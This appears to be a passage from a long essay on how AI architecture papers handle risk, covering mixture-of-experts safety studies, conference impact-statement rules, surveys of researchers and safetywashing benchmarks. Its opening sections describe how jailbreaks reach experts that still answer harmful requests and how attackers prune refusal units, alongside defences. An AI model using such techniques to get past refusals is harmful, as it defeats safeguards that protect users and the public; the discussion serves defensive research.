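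If developers train the router and the experts together, the router may learn to send dangerous requests to experts that already refuse them. The model then passes its safety tests, but the experts that used to answer such requests haven't changed, and a jailbreak (a request reworded to get past the refusals) can still reach them. When Liang and colleagues restored the original routing after ordinary safety training, the safety gains collapsed.

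Their remedy starts with pairs of requests that have the same harmful purpose. The model refuses the plain version but answers the reworded one. For every expert, they calculate

Δ = share of successful jailbreaks that activate the expert − share of refused requests that activate it

If an expert is active for 70% of the successful jailbreaks and 20% of the refused requests, Δ is 0.5. Liang and colleagues treat experts whose Δ exceeds a chosen threshold as critical for safety. They freeze the router and train only those experts to refuse. Then they freeze the experts and train the router to treat a reworded request more like the plain one. They alternate between the two steps, checking in each round that the model still refuses the plain request and answers the reworded one.

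The router needs training because no finite set of attacks will identify every vulnerable expert. Repairing the experts also changes the router's inputs, so it can send harmless requests to experts that now refuse more readily. In one test without router training, the rate of needless refusals rose by 12 percentage points. Liang and colleagues report that repairing the experts and training the router gave three models, the largest with 47 billion parameters, near-perfect resistance to single-message jailbreaks. The exact rates depend partly on the separate language model used to classify answers as harmful.

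Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, studied a later version of the design, which adds shared experts that process every piece of text. Dai and colleagues had introduced these to hold common knowledge that several experts would otherwise each have to store. For an input x, the output of such a layer is

h(x) = Σ gₛ(x) + Σ rₑ(x) fₑ(x)

The first sum covers the shared experts. The second covers the routed experts, where rₑ(x) is 1 if the router selects expert e and 0 otherwise. An attacker who manipulates the router can change which experts contribute to the second sum but can't remove any from the first.

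Meng and colleagues use this property for defence. They attach small trainable components to the shared experts and train them on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, altering at most 0.25% of the model's parameters. They tested the method against harmful requests, jailbreaks and malicious retraining. They ran these tests with and without pruning, in which an attacker disables the individual units most responsible for refusals. They report that the method reduced attackers' success rate by up to 60%, while average capability fell by at most 1.4%. Combined with a defence for the router, it cut the success rate to 4.8%, less than a fifth of the rate with the router defence alone.

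The 60% figure is a best case, and someone who has the model's weights can retrain or edit the shared experts too. The shared experts' advantage is that they are always active, even though their density of units that support refusals was only 63% to 89% of that in the routed experts in the four models examined.

Meng and colleagues list DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM, Kimi, Hunyuan, Llama and Gemma among the model families that use shared experts. They say nobody had studied these experts as a dedicated safety component before. If they are right, developers across much of the open-weight industry adopted shared experts before anyone had studied them in that role.

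The two studies weaken the argument that a model's structure is neutral and only its training or use can be dangerous, but they don't show that the original designers overlooked something obvious. Attackers can bypass refusals only after someone has trained the model to refuse, and a team comparing routers on a newly pretrained model has no refusals to test. The designers could have said that the model's behaviour would depend on which experts the router selected, but they probably couldn't have said how attackers would exploit that dependence.

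Neither paper would change the own-risk rate for architecture papers. To find out whether anyone has examined an architecture's risks, a researcher would need to search the later papers that cite it and record the first one that tests those risks. The time between the architecture paper and that one would show how long developers used the design before its risks were tested.

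## When conferences require a statement on impact

The influential papers that Birhane and colleagues read all predate 2020. That year, NeurIPS began to require an impact statement, a passage on the possible consequences of the work. ICML now has a similar rule, and conferences on language processing have rules of their own. Such a rule changes the words in a conference's papers from one year to the next, even if researchers' views stay the same. Anyone who counts safety vocabulary in full texts therefore needs to know which rule applied to each paper.

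### The rules from 2020 to 2026

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) set out the first version of this requirement. Every submission had to include a statement of the work's potential broader impact, including its ethical aspects and its good and bad consequences for society. The statement did not count toward the eight-page limit. In its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2020) promised not to reject any paper because of the statement alone, although reviewers would check whether it was adequate.

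For theoretical work, NeurIPS also offered the sentence "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence". For a method or an application, it suggested a paragraph that named a positive impact, then some negative consequences, then what might happen if the system failed.

*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact* (2020) presented survey results to inform the next version of the impact statement, "should it remain a requirement". The separate section lasted one year. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, program chairs Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained that authors wanted more guidance and more freedom over where to discuss impact. The chairs replaced the section with a checklist question on whether the authors had discussed negative societal impacts. Any such discussion now had to fit within the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight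 pages to nine.

NeurIPS still uses the checklist. According to its handbook (NeurIPS, 2026), papers don't need a section titled "broader impacts", but authors should still consider negative impacts and may discuss them anywhere in the paper. The checklist question on broader impacts in the 2026 template covers both positive and negative impacts. Authors answer yes, no or N/A and add a sentence or two of justification. The organisers reject a paper without review if it has no checklist, but they don't normally reject one because of a "no".

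The guidance under that question says that NeurIPS expects many papers to be foundational, with no tie to a particular application, but that authors should point out a harmful use if there is a "direct path" to it. For example, someone who improves the quality of a generative model might mention deepfakes, but someone with a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks doesn't need to mention that it could help people train deepfake generators faster. A new image generator resembles the first case, while a new router for a mixture-of-experts model is closer to the second. Many designers of general-purpose layers can therefore follow the guidance without discussing misuse. The engineers with the memory-saving attention layer could reasonably argue that their work has a direct path to harm or that it doesn't.

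In 2026, ICML requires a separate impact statement but offers a standard text for work with only the familiar consequences of progress in machine learning. The text begins "This paper presents work whose goal is to advance the field of machine learning" and then mentions "many potential societal consequences", "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Authors may copy it word for word, but ICML encourages them to consider whether they have more to say and points out that the statement will be visible if a reviewer later flags the paper for ethics review.

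The conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which cover language processing, share a reviewing system called ACL Rolling Review. It rejects any paper without a section on limitations, which was optional before the December 2023 round. A section on ethical considerations is still optional. Authors must also complete a checklist, adapted largely from the 2021 NeurIPS one, which includes the question "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" ACL Rolling Review expects many papers to be foundational, but encourages authors to discuss risks if they see a path to any application, good or bad. This guidance covers more papers than the NeurIPS guidance does.

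| Conference | What authors must provide | Where a discussion of harm goes |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | Impact statement | Separate section, outside the page limit |
| NeurIPS 2021 | Checklist answer | Anywhere, within the page limit |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Checklist answer with a short justification | Anywhere, within the page limit |
| ICML 2026 | Impact statement, or the standard text | Separate section, outside the page limit |
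| ACL conferences, 2026 | Limitations section and checklist answer | Optional ethics section, outside the page limit |

A paragraph on misuse now counts toward the page limit at NeurIPS, but not at ICML or the ACL conferences, so at NeurIPS it takes up space that authors could use for another experiment. If ICML papers discuss harm more often than NeurIPS papers do, this difference may be part of the reason.

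### What authors wrote in 2020

In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues extracted the impact statements from all 1,898 papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2020. They could automate this because every statement had its own section. Since 2021, researchers have had to search each NeurIPS paper in full for such passages.

The impact statements had a mean length of 169 words and a median of 138. The shortest had two words. The longest, in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, had 4,337 words and raised the mean for language-processing papers from 223 words to 340.

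To find authors who had opted out, Ashurst and colleagues assumed that anyone who wrote more than 60 words had made an attempt. They read the 361 shorter statements and classified 185 papers as opt-outs, about 10% of the sample. They found 74 statements ambiguous and counted 45 of those as opt-outs. The rate would have been 7% if they had counted none of the ambiguous statements and 11% if they had counted all of them. They didn't check whether the longer statements had any content, so the 10% isn't an estimate of how many statements were empty.

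The rate varied much more by subject than by employer or region:

| Subject area | Papers | Opted out | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 1,898 | 10% | 169 |

NeurIPS had no subject area for architectures, and most architecture papers were probably among the 325 under deep learning. Subtracting the four areas in the table leaves six areas, including deep learning, with about 100 opt-outs among 1,218 papers (8%). If architecture papers were typical of that group, more than nine in ten contained some kind of statement. None of the nine architecture papers from 2018 and 2019 in Birhane and colleagues' sample mentioned negative potential. The two figures measure different things, since a statement can describe only benefits,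 but the rule must account for most of the increase in text about impact.

Authors wrote more about benefits than about harms. On average, a statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 1.3 of "strength", compared with 3.6 of "negative" and 0.6 of "limitation", or about 1.4 favourable words for every unfavourable one. The measure is crude, because a sentence such as "we foresee no negative consequences" adds to the unfavourable count. NeurIPS had asked for both benefits and harms, so some authors may have included a drawback only to comply.

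Privacy, fairness, robustness and safety were common themes, but word counts can't show how specific the authors were about them. One ambiguous statement said that the method "brings risk" and didn't elaborate. Another anticipated no impacts beyond those already well understood. A search for "risk" would count the first the same as a detailed account of who might misuse the method and how.

Measuring specificity requires close reading. Ashurst and colleagues describe an analysis by Nanayakkara and colleagues, who read a sample of 300 statements. Their themes included specificity, how certain authors were, and whether authors described an impact as good or bad. They also recorded the remedies authors recommended. A count of architecture papers could use the same categories.

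### How the rules distort a full-text count

Nine search words, from "safety" to "regulation", missed both relevant papers in Birhane and colleagues' sample. The 2026 NeurIPS checklist contains all of them except "alignment" and "governance", counting plurals. NeurIPS tells authors to keep the checklist's questions and guidance in the file, and publishes the checklist with the accepted paper. A search of complete NeurIPS papers for the nine words would therefore match every paper that follows the instructions, and the mention rate would be 100% even if no author had written about harm.

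Changes to the rules can also create a false trend. Beygelzimer and colleagues explained that in 2021 the checklist questions and answers appeared at the end of each submission, but authors could leave them out of the published version. By 2026 the checklist was compulsory in the final version and came with long guidance that includes the word "misuse". A search for "misuse" could therefore show a large rise between those years even if authors discussed misuse no more often.

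The examples in the guidance may influence which harms authors mention. In 2021, the chairs' examples of negative impacts included the environmental harm from training huge models. The examples under the 2026 question don't include it, although the NeurIPS code of ethics still covers the environment. If fewer authors now mention energy use, this omission could be one reason.

The ACL conferences have introduced a similar source of false hits. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), accepted papers at EMNLP, an ACL conference, include their completed checklists as appendices starting in 2025, and later ACL conferences follow the same rule. ACL Rolling Review also announced that ACL's own 2025 conference would resume publishing checklists, so some earlier papers may contain them too. If the appendices reproduce the checklist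 questions, all these papers contain the word "risk".

ICML's standard text causes fewer false matches for most word lists because it contains only one of the nine words, "societal". If a list includes that word, the error can still be large. Suppose 600 of 1,000 ICML papers use the standard text, and 100 of the other 400 discuss a risk of their own contribution. A search for "societal" would match at least 60% of the papers, although only 10% discuss such a risk. Dropping "societal" removes those false matches but also excludes any paper that describes a real harm using no other word on the list.

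### Removing the template text

A program can remove most of this text before the search. For NeurIPS papers, it finds the checklist by its heading and moves it to a separate field. It then compares that field with that year's template and deletes the questions and guidance, leaving only the authors' answers. The researcher needs each year's template because the wording changes.

The remaining answers may still be copied. The denial of risk in the paper on spiking neural networks, for example, is nearly word for word the explanation of N/A in the NeurIPS guidance. A copied denial is weaker evidence of reflection than one that gives a reason.

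For ICML papers, the program isolates the impact statement, converts it to lower case, and rejoins words broken across lines. It then deletes exact copies of the standard sentences and marks the paper as "standard text used". If nothing remains, the authors added no text of their own.

Authors also edit the standard text, so exact matching will miss some copies. One remedy is to compare runs of five consecutive words. The second standard sentence has 19 words, which gives 15 such runs. If an author replaces "our work" with "our router", five runs change and the other ten (67%) still match. A program that flags any sentence sharing more than half its runs with the standard text would catch this copy.

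Now suppose the engineers begin with the same words but finish differently: "There are many potential societal consequences of our work, including police searches of intercepted mail." Five of this sentence's 11 runs match, or 45%, so the program would correctly keep it. But if the ending were slightly shorter, the program would delete a real disclosure. It should therefore delete only exact copies automatically and send near matches to a human reader.

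Language models need explicit instructions about these sentences too. Authors who use the sentence NeurIPS offered in 2020 deny any foreseeable consequence, while those who use ICML's acknowledge many without discussing them. A model asked whether the authors acknowledge consequences for society could reasonably answer no for the first and yes for the second, although in both cases the authors may only have copied a sentence. The prompt should include the standard texts and assign them a separate category.

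A useful record would sort papers into five groups by their impact statements: no statement, standard text only, a reasoned denial, a general remark about the field, and a specific risk of the contribution. The researcher should also check which version of each paper is in the corpus. ICML now publishes the originally submitted version of every accepted paper alongside the final one, so a researcher who includes both would count each paper twice.

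### Reflection or formula

Supporters of impact statements hope that having to write about consequences makes researchers think about them. The 2020 data partly support this. Three quarters of theory papers included a statement of some kind, although NeurIPS had made it optional for very theoretical work. Ashurst and colleagues found that some authors engaged thoughtfully and a few investigated ethical issues in depth.

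But reviewers were checking the statements, so writing a paragraph was the safe choice even for authors who had no interest in the question. The longest statement is also poor evidence of the rule's effect, because OpenAI's researchers might have written at length about the dangers of GPT-3 without any requirement. Ashurst and colleagues had no comparison group of similar papers without the rule, so their data can't show how much reflection it caused.

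Critics can point out that the conferences supplied stock wording and that authors had little to gain by going further. The problems Ashurst and colleagues found include incentives to play down negative impacts and a lack of incentive to engage deeply. NeurIPS wouldn't reject a paper for its statement alone, so authors took almost no risk by writing a bland paragraph instead of a candid one that could worry a reviewer.

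NeurIPS has tried to change that incentive. Its 2021 chairs promised to instruct reviewers to reward authors for being open about negative impacts, and the 2026 NeurIPS handbook contains similar advice, though reviewers may not follow it. The chairs also built the checklist into the template so that authors would see it while writing, when they could still act on it. But by then, authors have usually chosen the architecture and run most of the experiments.

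Standard wording can also be the right choice. If a team proves a theorem about convergence, a long impact statement would be mostly speculation, and readers would learn more from one honest sentence. ICML provides standard text that such a team can use. But a team with a serious risk to report can use the same text, and readers can't tell from the statement alone which kind of team wrote it.

Ashurst and colleagues caution that 2020 was the requirement's first year, with little guidance and few examples to follow, so it can't show what a mature requirement would achieve. They recommend better incentives, clearer expectations and more open deliberation. The chairs found that authors wanted more guidance, which suggests that at least some of the thin statements came from people who didn't know what to write.

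A better test is now possible because ICML also publishes the reviews and the discussion between reviewers and authors for papers accepted in 2026. Researchers could compare the impact statement in each submission with the final version and check whether a reviewer had commented on it. If authors replaced the standard text with a specific risk after such a comment, that would be evidence that review had prompted them to reconsider. Comparing papers on similar subjects by the same team at ICML and NeurIPS would help separate the effect of the rule from the team's habits.

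## What silence shows about the norms of research

Of the 100 influential papers that Birhane and colleagues read, 98 didn't mention any negative potential. Concluding from this that the authors either didn't see a risk or gave it no weight is what historians call an argument from silence. Its premise is that authors who saw a relevant risk would have written about it.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that authors would have mentioned a risk if they had seen one, but a count of papers can show only that they mentioned none in the sections searched. The argument also assumes that there was a risk to see, which is plausible for a method of swapping faces in videos but doubtful for a proof about convergence.

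### How much a silent paper can tell us

A paper's silence about risk is strong evidence that its author didn't consider one if authors who consider risks usually mention them. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 authors considered a risk of their own work, and the other 700 never mention one. If only 10% of the 300 would mention the risk in their papers, 970 authors are silent, and 270 of them (28%) had considered a risk. Reading a silent paper should then lower our estimate of the chance that its author considered a risk only from 30% to 28%. If 90% would mention it, 730 authors are silent, and only 30 of them had considered a risk, so our estimate should fall to 4%.

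Write a for the share of authors who considered a risk and w for the chance that such an author writes about it. The share of silent authors who had considered a risk is then

a(1 − w) / (1 − aw)

In this model, the mention rate is the product of a, the share of authors who considered a risk, and w, the share of those authors who would write about it. The 2% rate in Birhane and colleagues' sample is consistent with 20% of authors considering a risk and 10% of those writing about it, or with about 2% considering one and 90% of those writing about it. It is also consistent with every author considering a risk and one in 50 writing about it. Reading more papers would make the 2% more precise, but it wouldn't separate a from w.

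If w is 10% for each paper and the papers are independent, ten silent papers by the same author lower the estimate from 30% to 13%. The real drop is smaller, because whatever kept the author from writing about risk in one paper, such as a page limit or a habit learned from a supervisor, probably applied to the other nine too.

In 2020, the first year NeurIPS required impact statements, about nine in ten papers contained some kind of statement, so what authors write evidently depends a great deal on what a conference asks for. But the rule may also have prompted some of them to think about harm.

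Silence is better evidence about norms than about private thoughts. A norm is something that members of a field expect of one another. If nearly all of a field's accepted and most-cited papers leave out a subject, reviewers evidently didn't insist on it, whatever the authors were thinking. This holds even if w is low, because an author who sees a risk but leaves it out, knowing that nobody expects a paragraph about it, is still following the norm.

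### Rival explanations

There are several reasons why authors might not write about harm. Because they all predict silence, silence alone can't tell us which is right, and we have to look at what else each explanation predicts:

| Why the authors wrote nothing | What we should also find |
|---|---|
| They never thought about harm | They can't name a specific risk of their design when an interviewer asks |
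| They leave risk to specialists | Specialists do examine the design later |
| Page limits and reviewers' tastes discourage it | The same authors discuss risks in appendices, talks or blog posts |
| They judged that the work has no distinct risk | Silence is common in theory and rare where misuse is obvious, and authors can give their reasons |
| They believe that methods are neutral | Silence is common even where misuse is obvious, and authors hold users responsible |
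| They discuss it somewhere else | A system card or companion paper covers the same design |

Some authors may sincerely judge that their work has no distinct risk. This fits the 2020 statements, where a quarter of theory papers opted out but only 2% of application papers did. Other authors may be unable to tell. According to *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025), which draws on earlier studies, researchers on theoretical or foundational projects often struggle to anticipate consequences, particularly diffuse or indirect ones. But neither explanation works well for the papers in Birhane and colleagues' sample on face swapping and on identifying people, because the harms were already well known.

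Reviewers' tastes may matter because claims about risk need a different kind of evidence. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, contrasts mainstream AI research, where researchers show what a system can do on average, with safety research, where they have to show that it won't do certain things even in the worst case. A designer can support a claim of higher accuracy with one row of benchmark results, but has nothing comparable to support a paragraph on misuse, and a reviewer may dismiss it as speculation. An author who leaves the paragraph out may therefore be avoiding an unsupported claim. This is a plausible extension of Navaie's contrast, but Navaie didn't study what reviewers wrote.

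If the authors discussed the risk elsewhere, a reader should be able to find the document. But companies don't always publish a system card. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on independent assessment of AI companies' safety practices, cites an April 2025 TechCrunch article headlined "OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report". University researchers who don't release a product usually have no system card.

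Some discussion takes place before the research begins. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* mentions the Ethics and Society Review, a scheme meant to make project funding depend on researchers engaging with ethical and social questions. A search of published papers would miss what researchers wrote about these questions in a grant application, however careful it was.

Several explanations can apply to the same author. Someone who expects reviewers to object, for example, may also find it convenient to believe that specialists will deal with the problem. A survey could help separate these explanations by asking researchers whose papers don't mention safety to name the most serious misuse of their design, and then asking why they left it out. Never having thought about misuse may explain the omission for researchers who can't name one, but not for those who name one straight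 away.

### What researchers say when asked

No one seems to have surveyed architecture designers on those questions, but researchers have asked AI scientists about risk and responsibility in general. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on arXiv between 2020 and early 2024. They analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024.

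In one open question, respondents were asked what worried them most about AI. Of the 3,718 people who answered, only 1.4% said that nothing did. About 85% of all respondents named a worry, even if everyone who left the question blank is counted as having none. The most common worry was malicious use (11%), followed by misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). About 3% named existential risk.

Other surveys had similar results. O'Donovan and colleagues describe one by Bao and colleagues of 2,352 AI scientists, of whom 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the proportion among the public. Only 0.2% were indifferent. So by the mid-2020s, nearly all AI researchers must have known that AI might do harm. But these questions were about AI as a whole. A researcher can worry about fake videos without connecting them to the image generator in their own paper, and the own-risk rate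 depends on that connection.

The answers on responsibility are harder to interpret. Two thirds of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects. This doesn't fit the idea that belief in neutral methods is widespread. Yet nearly a quarter of the answers to the open question concerned what other people do with AI, such as misusing it or trusting it uncritically. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for their research and society for what people do with it.

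Both results make sense if the designer of an attention layer doesn't think of the layer as an AI system. The statement about responsibility didn't define "create", and many respondents may have been thinking of the company that releases a chatbot. According to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey, AI researchers and the public differ on who is responsible for keeping the use of AI safe. The researchers also preferred the public to be involved downstream, in how society uses the technology, rather than upstream, in the research itself.

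About 40% of respondents also said that companies and researchers shouldn't develop AI as quickly as possible, while 29% said they should, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). But 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, and another 33% thought the two were about equal. Someone who sees more benefits than risks could be aware of a risk and still consider it too small, relative to the benefits, to need a paragraph in a paper.

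The respondents may not be typical. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but they analysed responses from only 4.3% of the people they invited. They acknowledge that people interested in such questions are more likely to answer. Most respondents (77%) worked at universities or research organisations, whereas 55% of the 2018 and 2019 papers in Birhane and colleagues' sample had a company author. Agreeing with a statement about responsibility also takes much less effort than acting on it.

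The interviews in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) suggest one reason why people who accept the principle may not apply it to themselves. Participants largely agreed that AI was already affecting society, but they found it hard to decide who was responsible for the problems. One participant described current AI systems as "bits on bits on bits on bits". Some of those who struggled were developers. Other developers urged their peers to accept responsibility, and one argued in 2023 that they couldn't shift it onto the data. The designer of a new layer adds one of those bits, and may sincerely believe that someone else is responsible.

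### Who works with whom

If designers leave risk to specialists, it matters whether the two groups have much contact. The closest evidence concerns contact between safety researchers and ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller linked two authors if they had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. In the network of 4,564 authors, 83.1% of the links joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. Judging by their figures for each group, about half of the links would have done so if authors had chosen their co-authors at random.

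The two communities aren't completely separate. Across their papers, 51% of these authors used keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller emphasise that contact depends on a few well-connected people, because the top 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two sides. But the figure was still 53% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of that concentration comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few people have very many co-authors.

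This evidence is consistent with specialisation, but it can't show whether architecture designers are isolated from either group. The network includes only papers that passed a filter for safety or ethics, so it leaves out anyone who has published only architecture papers. Researchers in any speciality also tend to write with their own colleagues. Without a comparable figure for, say, computer vision and robotics, we can't tell whether 83% is unusual.

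Data on funding and affiliation suggest that interest in safety has spread well beyond the organisations devoted to it. The AI Safety Research Tracker searched the text of safety papers for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a connection to one of them. In 2026, 150 of 954 did (16%). Papers with no such connection accounted for about 800 (85%) of the 945-paper increase in the yearly total.

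The Tracker's creators estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations. Correcting for this would raise the 150 only to about 167. Leaving an important funder off their list would be a bigger problem, because every paper that depended on its money would count as unconnected.

The growth outside this circle is evidence that more than a small, separately funded group cares about safety. But some authors may choose the subject because it is popular and helps them get papers accepted. And a researcher who writes a safety paper one year may still leave risk out of an architecture paper the next.

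### Specialists or every author

The first argument for specialisation is competence. Someone who designs attention layers knows about memory and speed, but may know little about how police forces search mail or how criminals commit fraud. If a conference makes this person write about misuse, they will probably be guessing. Liang and colleagues, by contrast, could show how attackers get past the refusals of mixture-of-experts models because they knew how to build and test such attacks. The consequences of a design also depend on later decisions about training data, safeguards and customers, which its designers don't make.

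Researchers' time is limited too. If they spent two working days on the possible harms of each of the 12,300 or so papers at the three largest conferences in 2025, it would take more than 100 years of work. Specialists might achieve more in the same time by concentrating on the few designs that seem dangerous. They are also more independent, since authors have an interest in describing their own work as harmless.

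The first argument for each author's responsibility is that the designers know before anyone else what a new structure can do. Until they publish, only they can change it, delay it or withhold it. Safety specialists study it later, if at all. Many developers, for example, had adopted shared experts before Meng and colleagues studied them as a safety component. Only about 8% of papers at ICLR and ICML in 2026 were about safety, and few of those can have been about new architectures.

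Authors also don't have to do the specialists' work. If the designers of a router notice that it sends most of the dangerous requests to the same two experts, they can report in one sentence what a specialist might otherwise need months to discover. Authors who claim in their introduction that a design will benefit society have another reason to mention harms, because they have already gone beyond the technical results.

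Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the problems with dividing work too neatly, though they are writing about safety and ethics researchers. In what they call compartmentalised coexistence, each group works on its own subject and leaves the other's alone. This can help hold a coalition together, but the groups may overlook problems that belong to both subjects and reinvent each other's ideas. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also describe disengagement, in which people avoid difficult questions by insisting on the technical work. Either could explain why an architecture paper doesn't discuss risk. If the designers are relying on specialists, they should at least be able to say who those specialists are.

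Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether specialists actually examine new architectures soon after publication. If they do, little is lost when designers write nothing about safety. Even then, specialists can't investigate an unusual property that the designers noticed but didn't report, so designers have a strong reason to report it. They have much less reason to discuss safety when an architecture offers a small gain in speed with no consequences they know of.

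### Why a mention is weak evidence too

Authors can write about safety for reasons other than concern. Suppose again that 30% of authors considered a risk, but the conference now requires a statement. Of those who considered a risk, 90% write something, and so do 80% of those who didn't. Out of 1,000 authors, 270 from the first group and 560 from the second write a statement, so a statement raises the probability that its author had considered a risk only from 30% to 33%. Silence is more informative under this rule, because only 30 of the 170 silent authors (18%) had considered a risk.

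Results on safety benchmarks can also be misleading. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title to mean presenting general improvements in capability as progress in safety, and tests how easily this can happen by comparing safety benchmark scores with a measure of general capability.

For that measure, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They gave each model a single capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores on which the models differ most. This capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 100% means the order is the same,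 and −100% means it is reversed. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
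| TAP | Resists automatically written jailbreaks | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks hazardous biological knowledge | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. TruthfulQA correlates with general capability about as strongly as another capability test would.

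A better architecture often produces a more capable model with the same amount of computing. The model's score on TruthfulQA will probably rise, and the authors can accurately report a gain on a safety benchmark. The model will probably also know more about dangerous biology, but the authors won't know this unless they test for it. The paper would count towards the mention rate, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the architecture makes models safer overall.

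Ren and colleagues suggest three reasons why people label capability work as safety research. Other researchers may assume that anything from a well-known safety team is safety research, companies want to appear responsible, and applicants want to appeal to funders. Ren and colleagues don't measure how common each reason is, but they give an example in which Google DeepMind used part of a bias test called BBQ as a safety metric. The test's creators had presented that part as a question-answering task for comparison, and its correlation with capability was 76.8%.

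A benchmark that correlates highly with general capability can still be useful, because a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better in that respect, whatever the cause. Authors can also compare two architectures at the same level of general capability to see whether one has a specific safety advantage. But Ren and colleagues say that researchers have often ignored such controls. The models in their study date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact correlations may not hold for current models.

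Navaie scored ten papers about alignment and related subjects. Nine met the standard for discussing limitations or remaining risks, which Navaie describes as deliberately low, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. Eight papers examined in a separate audit contained almost no structured or quantified statements of uncertainty.

### Limits for rare mentions

Finding no papers out of ten that cite an independent check is compatible with a wide range of true rates. If 10% of all such papers cited one, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Navaie therefore reports a 95% Wilson interval of 0% to 27.8%.

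For n papers with an observed share q, the limits of this interval are

[q + z²/2n ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If the count is zero, the upper limit simplifies to z² / (n + z²), or about 3.84 / (n + 3.84). Applied to some rare mentions, the method gives the following ranges:

| What the count covers | Papers | Observed share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
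| Independent check of the main claim (Navaie) | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0–27.8% |
| Any negative potential (Birhane and colleagues) | 2 of 100 | 2% | 0.6–7.0% |
| Race, in safety abstracts (Silva) | 8 of 2,182 | 0.37% | 0.19–0.72% |
| Black or African-diaspora communities, in safety abstracts (Silva) | 0 of 2,182 | 0% | 0–0.18% |

Other methods give slightly different limits. For 2 of 100, the more conservative exact binomial method gives a lower limit of 0.2% instead of 0.6%.

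All these intervals assume a random sample, but Birhane and colleagues did not sample randomly. Silva labelled every safety paper the study identified at ten conferences, so those papers have no sampling error. The upper limit of 0.18% applies only if we treat them as a random sample from a larger body of similar research.

The intervals also don't account for mistakes in labelling. If Silva's model detected only 80% of the abstracts that name Black communities, the upper limit would rise from 0.18% to about 0.22%. A safety paper might also name Black communities in its experiments but not in its abstract, and intervals calculated from abstracts don't account for that.

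Silva takes the zero as evidence that the field's idea of safety leaves out racial harm. Most of the safety frameworks that leading AI companies publish have no threshold for discriminatory harm, although NVIDIA and Cohere include such harm in theirs. Silva argues that these frameworks influence which tests researchers build and, through those tests, which research gets funded and published.

Part of the result follows from Silva's definitions, which place research on discrimination under ethics. A paper mainly about racial harm could hardly have counted as a safety paper, so it isn't surprising that no safety paper made race central. But a safety paper could still have mentioned race briefly, for example in a red-teaming abstract that names the groups a model's outputs insulted. It is more informative that none mentioned Black communities even in this way.

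Division of labour explains some of this silence. Silva found 254 papers that focused on race, and 55% of them appeared at three ethics conferences that published only 2.5% of the corpus. Silva doesn't accept this as an excuse, because the division determines whose harm counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as bias. The papers on race also reflect this separation, since only three of them describe racial harm in terms of safety.
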